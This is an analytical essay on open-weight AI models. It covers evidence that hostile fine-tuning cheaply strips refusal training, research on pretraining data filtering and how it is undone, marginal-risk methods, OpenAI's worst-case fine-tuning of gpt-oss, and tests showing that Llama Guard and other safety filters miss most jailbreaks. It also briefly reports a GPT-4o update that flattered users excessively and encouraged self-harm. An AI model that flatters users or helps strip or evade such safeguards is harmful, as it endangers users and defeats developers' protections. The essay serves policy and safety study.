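# The defense of open-weight AI models: marginal risk, system-level safety and the limits of refusal training

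## The conceptual argument: what refusal training was meant to stop

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training. In pretraining, the long and expensive part, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up facts and skills along the way. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training that changes the pretrained model's behavior using a small set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and developers then train the model further to give the kind of answers they rated well.

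Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a hosting company, whereas anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer gives up by publishing weights. The company behind a closed model can put filters around it, watch for misuse, suspend accounts and withdraw a faulty version. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models. Anyone with a copy can switch off any filter that came with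 it, and OpenAI cannot see what they ask the model.

The owner can also easily fine-tune the refusals away, as both sides of the debate over open weights accept. Casper and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning typically fails within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, a step being one small adjustment of the weights. Even methods designed to withstand such tampering last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 100 examples can restore knowledge removed by "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that the defenses developers add after pretraining largely failed.

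People draw opposite conclusions from this, and some want to restrict release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report, proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous assessment of risk, because nobody can recall a model once it is published and fine-tuning can bypass its safeguards. This is less restrictive than a ban. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic, the closed-model company he runs, had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The disagreement is about models that have, or might have, such capabilities.

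Others conclude that everyone should stop relying on refusals. They argue that refusals never protected anyone from a determined attacker, meaning someone who can modify a model or pay someone else to do it. If so, a release that lets attackers remove the refusals gives up very little protection.

### Accidents and attackers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar made this case in late 2023 in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They use "model alignment" to mean techniques that change the model itself, chiefly RLHF. They divide the people these techniques might protect, or protect others from, into three groups.

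RLHF works well for ordinary users. Before it, OpenAI's GPT-3 could complete the innocent opening "Two Muslims walked into a" with an offensive stereotype, and no company could sell that to the public. Meta released its Galactica model in November 2022 and withdrew it within days because it produced biased nonsense. ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, appeared a couple of weeks later and became a business. Users can still trick a chatbot into producing abusive text, but they have to do it deliberately, and Narayanan and colleagues think it silly to blame the developer when they succeed.

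They call model alignment pointless against attackers who can write code or have even a small budget. A government looking for unknown software flaws can train its own model, and a scammer or terrorist group can pay someone to fine-tune an open-weight one. They argue that a worldwide ban on new open-weight models would not change this, because the models already in circulation are good enough for scams and disinformation. They conclude that defenders should assume models without refusals exist and protect what attackers will target, such as social media platforms and software code.

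That leaves casual misusers, such as a teenager who wants a dozen bullying messages that seem to come from different people. They use products and will not install and tinker with a model. A product's maker has many ways to stop them. The maker can withhold the settings that weaken refusals, scan for known trick prompts, and close the accounts of people who use those prompts. "None is bulletproof, but they don't need to be," write Narayanan and colleagues, who count refusals among the useful defenses.

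Narayanan and colleagues think refusals in a plain chatbot should be compared to content moderation on social media, where harmful posts slip through all the time and each does little damage, rather than to software security, where a single failure can be a disaster. By that standard, they think refusals work well. They make an exception for models with access to a user's email and documents, because an attacker can use a malicious message to hijack the model and steal data. They also expect the comparison to fail as models act with more autonomy. These caveats matter more now than in 2023, because people routinely run models as agents that search the web and carry out tasks.

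None of this rests on measurement. Even so, every test of refusals under fine-tuning has supported the claim about attackers. The claim about casual misusers depends on a guess about what people will bother to install, and later evidence supports it less well.

### The email and the link

The earlier essay was about attackers who break a model's refusals. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, March 2024) made a stronger claim, about misuse that doesn't require breaking them.

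Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent email to steal passwords or plant malicious software. Suppose an attacker asks a model for a message telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that the details are in the attachment. Any manager might ask for the same message. The attachment, or the webpage behind a link, makes it an attack, but the attacker adds that later and the model never receives it. No training could teach a model to tell the two requests apart, because they are worded identically. To be certain never to write a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any email. Spam scanners and lists of known malicious addresses work better because they check the part that does the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the effort against misuse to go into such downstream defenses, which operate where the harm would occur.

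They see the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. They say that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that a would-be bioterrorist struggles with materials, laboratory work and dissemination, where most questions would be about general biology. Disinformation doesn't have to contain falsehoods. They cite research in which true but misleading content raised vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false content did. A propagandist could have a model summarize real news accurately and add the misleading frame by hand.

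The argument applies to closed models as much as open ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if the defenses have to be outside the model in both cases, open and closed release may not differ much in safety. They recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. They also recommend having outsiders run adversarial tests as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

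They allow exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used. A model should refuse to produce sexual imagery of children, for example, and text copied from copyrighted works is another case. At first they also listed intimate images made without consent. After a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person pictured agreed, they used these images as an example of harm that depends on context instead, but added that refusing all nudity may still be a worthwhile tradeoff.

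They also concede that the host of a closed model can monitor its use and catch abuse afterwards, which matters more than the exceptions. This is much easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at the resulting attack, while the model has to judge each request alone. Fear of suspension or prosecution may also deter people. They could not tell how well such monitoring worked in practice, because developers published so little about it. A developer who publishes weights gives up this monitoring, however effective it is.

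### Objections

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied that May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024). He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind do not help. He is plainly right to correct the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but his argument is weaker against the essay itself, where they write "with a few exceptions" and deny that aligning models is useless. The remaining disagreement is over how many exceptions there are.

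Refusal training may do more good than they allow, because they hold model-level safeguards (protections in the weights themselves) to a stricter standard than other defenses. They are right that to be *sure* a model could not assist bioterrorists, it would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. But the 2023 essay did not require the defenses around a product to be bulletproof, and a spam filter is not certain to catch any given message. By that standard, a model that declines the most specialized and least innocent questions does some good even if it answers the rest. Phishing is also the example most favorable to their case, because a phishing email is made entirely of ordinary text, unlike detailed instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible.

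Their clearest exception is also a case where open weights have already caused harm. Casper et al. and Bengio et al. both report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery.

Some people could use a modified model but could not make one. The 2023 essay sorts misusers into those with skill or money and those who stick to products, and it mentions only in passing that models without refusals were already available for download. Thousands of these models are now public. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which separated originals from copies, found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026 and 8,164 compressed versions, many of them small enough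 to run on an ordinary computer. It also found 1,643 applications built on such models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. Some run as bots inside a messaging app and require no technical skill to use.

These numbers count files and downloads, not victims, and a language model did the sorting on Hugging Face. They do show that some people fall between product users and attackers. For these people, the original model's refusals are irrelevant once one capable volunteer has removed them and uploaded the result. This supports Narayanan and colleagues on the weakness of refusals, but it counts against their claim that casual misusers will run into a product's other defenses, because the bot is also a product and its maker left those defenses out on purpose.

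The largest gap in the argument is logical. If refusals do nothing against determined attackers, a developer deciding whether to publish a model should give its refusals no credit and should test the model in the state in which an attacker would have it. But it does not follow that the model in that state is harmless. The missing refusals hardly matter if the model can do nothing dangerous that people could not do already, but their weakness becomes a reason against release if it can. Developers seldom run the test that would distinguish these cases. Casper and colleagues could find published results of pre-release hostile fine-tuning for only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss.

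So the case for open weights needs a further premise, either that equivalent help is available elsewhere or that downstream defenses can cope. Narayanan and colleagues argue for the first premise in the case of scams and disinformation, where they say existing models suffice. That argument doesn't cover abilities that no published model has yet. On the second premise, spam filters have had a couple of decades to improve, but defenses for other targets have had less time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that downstream defenses place a great burden on the rest of society, that developers have a moral duty to bear some of it, and that no legal tool exists to make them.

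### Taking the knowledge out

The 2023 essay confined its claims to training that comes after pretraining. It allowed that changes to pretraining might be more robust, perhaps while hindering some legitimate uses. The main technical challenge to its argument has come from such changes. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can bring it out again. If the developer removes the relevant documents before training starts, there is much less to bring out, and an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

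In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the data, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A keyword list flagged documents containing two or more terms typical of the literature on biological threats. One version of the filter removed everything flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Another used a small classifier to readmit harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

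O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice quiz on fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. A model can score 46 percent on it by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no loss.

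The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best post-training defenses. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly weakened the post-training defenses but did not increase the filtered models' biothreat knowledge.

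O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model answers well if it is given the relevant passage, as a search tool would do, and that no defense they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. They add that a person with a search tool could look the passage up without the model. The models they tested were small, weak for their size and not trained for chat, and stronger attacks may exist. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Casper and colleagues note that another team found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, so the details of the filter may matter a good deal.

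Follow-up work in 2026 has made filtering look more effective, but has also shown how easily it can be undone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed single words and phrases, where earlier filters had removed whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures describe the model before any attack, not how much computing power an attack would need. In fine-tuning attacks, undoing the best token filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method.

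Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, also trained the model to predict some of them *worse*. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to restore normal performance on medical text, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. That is still only around 0.01% of the number of tokens used in pretraining.

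The low cost of these attacks supports the same point. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attack of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in rented computing. The paper's own experiments used models that predict protein sequences, which developers usually publish with open weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at viral tasks but not at others, though most of the decline was on a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences reversed the decline. This cost more for larger models, reaching $47 to $79 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

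An attacker with "even a small budget", in the 2023 essay's phrase, can afford to restore a filtered model. Only one person has to pay for this, because copies of the restored model can then spread as uncensored models have. Filtering also does nothing about phishing, which requires no special knowledge. It does mean that an attacker needs a body of good text on the missing subject and the skill to train on it, rather than the few examples of compliance that are enough to remove refusals. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, argues that AI agents able to do the engineering are reducing the need for that skill, which would leave cost as the only obstacle.

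The text may be harder to get. This was not a problem for the protein models, because the missing sequences are in a public database. But WMDP, the project that produced the biology quiz and its collection of papers, cost more than $200,000, and its contents are fairly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that dangerous material would be harder to assemble, and that this could become the attacker's main difficulty. They did not test how much of this material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be, and Casper and colleagues still list the question as open.

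## Audits and experiments: how much risk does a release add?

The argument about refusals left the defense of open weights in need of a further premise, that people can already get equivalent help elsewhere. This is a claim about marginal risk, which is a simple difference:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under a stated baseline

The hard part is choosing the baseline. Suppose, using invented figures, that one kind of attack causes 100 units of harm a year when attackers have only web search and older tools, 110 when they also have closed models, 118 when they also have today's open-weight models, and 120 once a new open-weight model is released. The new model adds 20 units compared with web search and older tools, 10 compared with having closed models but no open ones, and 2 compared with the situation just before its release. All three answers are correct, but a developer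 who gives only the last one leaves out 18 of the 20 units by which harm has risen.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list further baselines, such as human performance on the same task or the developer's own previous model. They explain that people use baselines because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can estimate a model's total risk with much confidence, but a comparison can still be informative. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should state the difference in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

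### Six steps and seven studies

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which they posted in February 2024 and presented that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The paper's 25 authors include Narayanan and Lazar, who had written about refusals the year before. They came from universities, civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and companies including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models. They wrote the paper in their own names, but some of their employers had a stake in its conclusions.

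They adapted their procedure from threat modeling in computer security. Anyone who claims that open weights make some kind of misuse worse should take six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal penalties), and how well they work.
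4. Give evidence of marginal risk. If the comparison is with a closed model, this includes checking whether the closed model's safeguards actually hold.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the new risk, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues then picked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and marked each of the six steps as done, partly done or missing. Only one study, an analysis of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, completed all six. Its researchers found that under 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of the computer-generated material came from the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion. They also reviewed the possible defenses and their weaknesses.

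The other six studies were incomplete, and four of them offered no evidence of marginal risk. The phishing study clearly identified the attackers but did not examine whether their emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not look at the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably matters more. The biosecurity study did not compare the model's help with what a person could find online.

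I take the audit to support only the claim that, as of early 2024, critics had not shown that open weights added much risk in most of these areas. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot establish by itself that open weights add risk. Such a study also doesn't establish that they add none. The sample was small and hand-picked, and it could include studies that did not compare open models with anything, so some were judged by a standard they were not designed to meet.

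The same standard applies to anyone who says a release adds little. Two studies from early 2024 provided some direct evidence for biology. They found that people with a language model gained no significantly better access to the relevant information than people with only the internet. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar result in the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, but they present it as a finding about the chatbots of 2023.

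### Software flaws and intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves and reached opposite verdicts.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, in which hackers, criminal groups or states use a model to find flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders had the same tools, along with layered security and bounties for people who report flaws. They could also use models, as Google had done in its malware scanner. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open-weight models. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because requests to find the flaw in a piece of code are often legitimate and a monitor would struggle to identify the malicious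 ones. When they tried one code sample, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both found the flaw.

That 2024 verdict depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not face a dramatic shift in the balance between attack and defense. Models have since become much better at finding flaws, so the verdict may no longer hold.

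By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues called the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, citing incidents with real victims. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But people can fine-tune an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person, and once they share the fine-tuned model, someone with no skill can use it. Developers of closed generators can block requests for such images.

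Defense is also harder in this case. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible to act against models built specifically to make such images and against the distribution of the images, though anonymous and encrypted channels limit both. Models already in circulation will remain usable for abuse even if every future model is safe.

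This last point shows how much the verdict depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues compared a world with open image generators to a world without them. If they had asked in 2024 how much risk one more generator of the same quality would add, the answer might have been almost none, although the harm to victims would have been just as large.

They acknowledged that their framework does not weigh marginal risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding one, so it cannot be used alone to decide whether to publish. It covers known kinds of misuse, but not risks that nobody has thought of. They also excluded scenarios in which AI systems themselves take power from people, which fit the method badly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates risk without language models and then the amount they add, and it notes that loss of control has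 no such baseline.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, risk assessments should test the model without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further.

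They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behavior the trainer wants. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it could operate a computer through a terminal.

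They compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The comparison with o3 also helped them judge whether gpt-oss was below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had rated o3 below that level, so a lower score than o3's suggested that gpt-oss was below it too.

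On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on the other three. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on the know-how test and did slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On long written answers about biological threats, it scored within the margin of error of all three open-weight models used for comparison. On a new troubleshooting test, both it and the version without the extra training scored clearly higher than those three. On four more tests, which the nonprofit SecureBio helped run, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with browsing.

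Wallace and colleagues trained the model in cybersecurity on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on harder, professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Every version scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless they received hints. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. The model failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily, and more security training did not fix these problems.

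They concluded that the release might add a little new biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

It is a much better test than counting refusals, but its errors could make the added risk look either too high or too low. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, so they probably overstated the lead of gpt-oss. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. For biology, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the help an attacker could get after bypassing o3's safeguards. If OpenAI's monitoring stops many such attackers, o3 gives them less help than this comparison assumes, and gpt-oss adds more risk.

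The experiment also measured capability, not risk. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for parts of an attack, and their scores don't measure how many attacks would follow or how many would succeed. Judged by the six steps, the experiment does well at identifying the attacker and comparing the model with others, but it does not estimate existing harm or the strength of existing defenses. OpenAI's staff also ran most of it themselves, on a model their company was preparing to release.

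*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends both worst-case fine-tuning and comparison with existing tools before release. Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, produced the framework jointly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues write that most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against baselines, which would mean the gpt-oss experiment had not become normal practice. But the source they cite is the January 2025 safety report, which predates gpt-oss, so their claim is weak evidence about 2026.

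### When each release becomes the next baseline

Wallace and colleagues qualified their result by warning that a series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. They therefore argue that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, make the same objection to marginal risk in general, that small increases can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable.

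Small increases in risk can compound across releases. Suppose ten models come out in succession and each raises risk by 5% over the level its predecessor left. Total risk then rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each developer measured correctly and truthfully reported 5%. The increases also grow in absolute terms. If risk began at 100 units, the first model adds 5 and the tenth adds nearly 8.

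*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen company safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. In an extreme case, Meta's framework of February 2025 treated a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading of that test, two equally dangerous open-weight models could both fall below the threshold, because either one could enable the catastrophe without the other.

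Companies can reasonably argue for taking competitors' models into account, because strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They add that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

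The objection assumes that each release adds risk. If a new model only repeats what free models already do, it may add almost none, and ten such models will not add up to much. Defenses can also improve between releases. In the invented example, if better defenses cut risk by 4% after each release, the total rise after ten releases is about 8% instead of 63%. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that stronger societal defenses could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Whether defenses keep pace has to be checked for each kind of misuse.

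Another reply is to keep the baseline fixed. If every developer measures against the technology of 2023, the tenth one has to report 63%. This makes the accumulation visible, but it doesn't settle what the tenth developer should do, since withholding the tenth model leaves the other nine in circulation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses one version of this problem by stating that developers must not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one.

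In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues reported "high-level consensus" that people should evaluate the risks of openness as marginal risk. The NTIA, a US government agency, had used the concept in its own report the year before. But Bengio and colleagues added the condition that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk. Such a level would determine how much risk is too much, which the consensus left open. The 2026 edition calls marginal risk "one approach" and stresses how complex it is to estimate. Kapoor and Bommasani both helped write that edition, so the more cautious wording can hardly be attributed to opponents of the idea.

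With a ceiling of 50% above the starting level, the first eight models in the example would pass and the ninth would not, although it adds the same 5% as the others. Its developer would call that unfair, and every developer would have a reason to publish early. These are real drawbacks, but without a ceiling the method would allow such releases to continue indefinitely. Companies have been slow to specify a ceiling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored how well each company defined its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify, and none reached 25%.

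## Tests of safety filters: Meta's system-level approach

The arguments about refusals and marginal risk consider the model by itself. A third argument for open weights is that most people use a model through a product, such as a shopping assistant or a tutoring app, and whoever runs the product can add system-level safeguards. These include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account suspensions. If these safeguards provide most of the protection, a model may be fit to publish even though nobody should offer it to the public without them.

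Meta, which makes the Llama family of open-weight models, has written this view down and built tools for it. Its 2023 Responsible Use Guide advised companies to filter everything that enters or leaves the model. The revised *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) describes a Llama model as one part of a larger system "that puts the developer in the driver seat". The "developer" here is the company building a product on Llama, usually called the deployer. Meta now calls the guide the Developer Use Guide on its web page.

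Meta leaves it to the deployer to choose a use for the model, write a content policy, fine-tune the model to fit, add filters and give users a way to report bad answers. It has sensible reasons for this. A list of banned sexual terms that suits one product would seriously impair a medical one. A filter strict enough to stop all help with scams may also block explanations of how a Ponzi scheme works or how to protect yourself from identity theft, and how much of that a business can tolerate depends on its customers. Meta also warns that if developers remove too much unsafe text from the training data, the model may fail to recognize unsafe content when someone later fine-tunes it for safety. The filtered biology models that O'Brien and colleagues trained don't settle whether this happens, because they hadn't been trained for chat.

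### How Llama Guard works

Meta's main filter is Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, introduced that December. It is itself a language model, and it works as follows:

1. The deployer gives it a numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable in each.
2. The deployer adds the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user's request or the chatbot's answer.
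3. Llama Guard outputs one word, "safe" or "unsafe".
4. If the word is "unsafe", a second line gives the numbers of the categories violated.

The deployer's own software then blocks the message, logs it or lets it through. Llama Guard classifies the user's question and the chatbot's answer separately because a safe question can get an unsafe answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo, which falls under "criminal planning". A deployer can change the policy by rewriting the list. The probability that the model assigns to its first word also serves as a score, so a cautious deployer can block messages that score as only somewhat suspicious.

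Inan and colleagues built the filter from the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters. They took opening requests from a public Anthropic dataset, used a Llama model to write a mixture of compliant and refusing answers, and asked Meta's in-house testers to label the results. This gave them 13,997 request-answer pairs in six hazard categories plus "safe". They trained the filter on three quarters of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

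Meta's researchers compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective, which websites use to screen comments. They scored each filter on how well it caught harmful text without flagging harmless text, across all possible cut-offs, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, requests | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
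| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat (real user requests) | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows favor Llama Guard because Meta's testers labeled that data by the same policy they had used for the training data, while the other tools follow their own policies. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and Llama Guard's lead in them is small or absent. With two to four examples per category added to its instructions, Llama Guard scored 0.872 on OpenAI's set, higher than OpenAI's tool.

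The data also included few examples involving biological and chemical weapons, the area that matters most to the debate over open weights. These weapons came under "guns and illegal weapons", which contained only 166 of the 13,997 requests, compared with 3,915 in criminal planning. Inan and colleagues acknowledged that nearly all the training text was in English and that an attacker might be able to manipulate the filter with a cleverly worded message, as with any language model.

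### Later versions and outside tests

Llama Guard 3, released in July 2024, covered more languages and a standard list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons. It came with Prompt Guard, which looks for attempts to trick or hijack a model, and Code Shield, which looks for insecure code in a model's output. Llama Guard 4 followed in April 2025 with the Llama 4 models. In *Llama Protections*, its guide to these tools, Meta advises deployers to combine them because no single filter prevents every risk.

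Outside tests support that advice. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten public filters on more than 1,400 prompts. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 let 97% of the harmless prompts through but caught only 22% of the harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did best overall, catching 82% of the harmful prompts and passing 91% of the harmless ones. But its accuracy was 91% on prompts from public collections and only 34% on 145 prompts written for the study, perhaps because it had seen the public ones, or others like them, in training. Two filters, from NVIDIA and IBM, sometimes answered the harmful request instead of screening it.

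These results are less damaging to Meta than they look. Most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, which are worded to trick a model out of its safeguards. Meta assigns those to Prompt Guard, which Young did not test. He did not test Llama Guard 4 either. Some of the new prompts are also hard to call harmful from their wording alone. In one, a person claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which a real supplier might also ask. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing emails, that harm depends on context the model doesn't have, applies to filters too.

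*SoK* (2025) tested filters against nine kinds of jailbreak and also compared their delay, memory use and false alarms. No filter was best on every measure. Prompt Guard had the highest combined score, despite signs that it missed attacks.

### What a filter catches, and for whom

In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 90 harmful requests, misses 10 and flags 396 harmless ones, more than four for every harmful request it catches. If only 10 of the requests were harmful, the filter would catch 9 and still flag about 400 harmless ones. Young measured worse rates for Qwen3Guard. At those rates, the filter in the first case would catch 82 harmful requests and flag up to about 870 harmless ones.

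The service is still much better off with the filter, because someone who sends many harmful requests will probably trigger it several times and draw attention to the account.

Now suppose the same 10,000 requests go to a private copy of the model whose owner hasn't installed the filter. The filter catches none of the 100 harmful requests, and a more accurate one wouldn't help unless the owner installed it. The people most likely to move to a private copy are those whose requests the service keeps blocking.

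Llama Guard and similar tools protect an honest deployer from its users and help companies that host open-weight models for others, but they do not stop an attacker who has a copy of the weights.

### The charge of fiction

In late 2024, Reuters reported that the Chinese military had built tools on Llama, and Meta replied that such use broke its acceptable use policy. *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called this reply meaningless because a company that has published its weights can't stop anyone from using them. The "safety layer" that Meta advertised was an optional download, and researchers had removed Llama 2's safety training for $200. Transformer asked Meta how often it enforced its policy, got no answer, and found no public case of enforcement.

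Its most telling example comes from Meta's own research on Llama 3, in which researchers found that the model could automate moderately persuasive phishing conversations. They expected deployers to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments", but someone who deploys the model for phishing has no reason to add them.

Meta's best defense is that it built these tools for companies making products, which the guide addresses throughout. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website wants the filter on, because customers may abuse the bot and its answers may embarrass the bank. By this argument, it is unfair to judge Llama Guard by whether it stops a military or a criminal gang, since they would be running the model themselves and could leave the filter off.

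That reply justifies the tools, but not everything Meta has claimed about them. According to Transformer, Meta's executives cited the safeguards in testimony to Congress and in the press as evidence that the company was a responsible steward of powerful technology. The filters are good evidence that honest businesses can use Llama safely, but because deployers may leave them out, they are no evidence of how much misuse a release will allow. Transformer didn't conclude that Meta should stop publishing weights, and granted that the benefits might well outweigh the downsides, but it wanted the company to admit the downsides.

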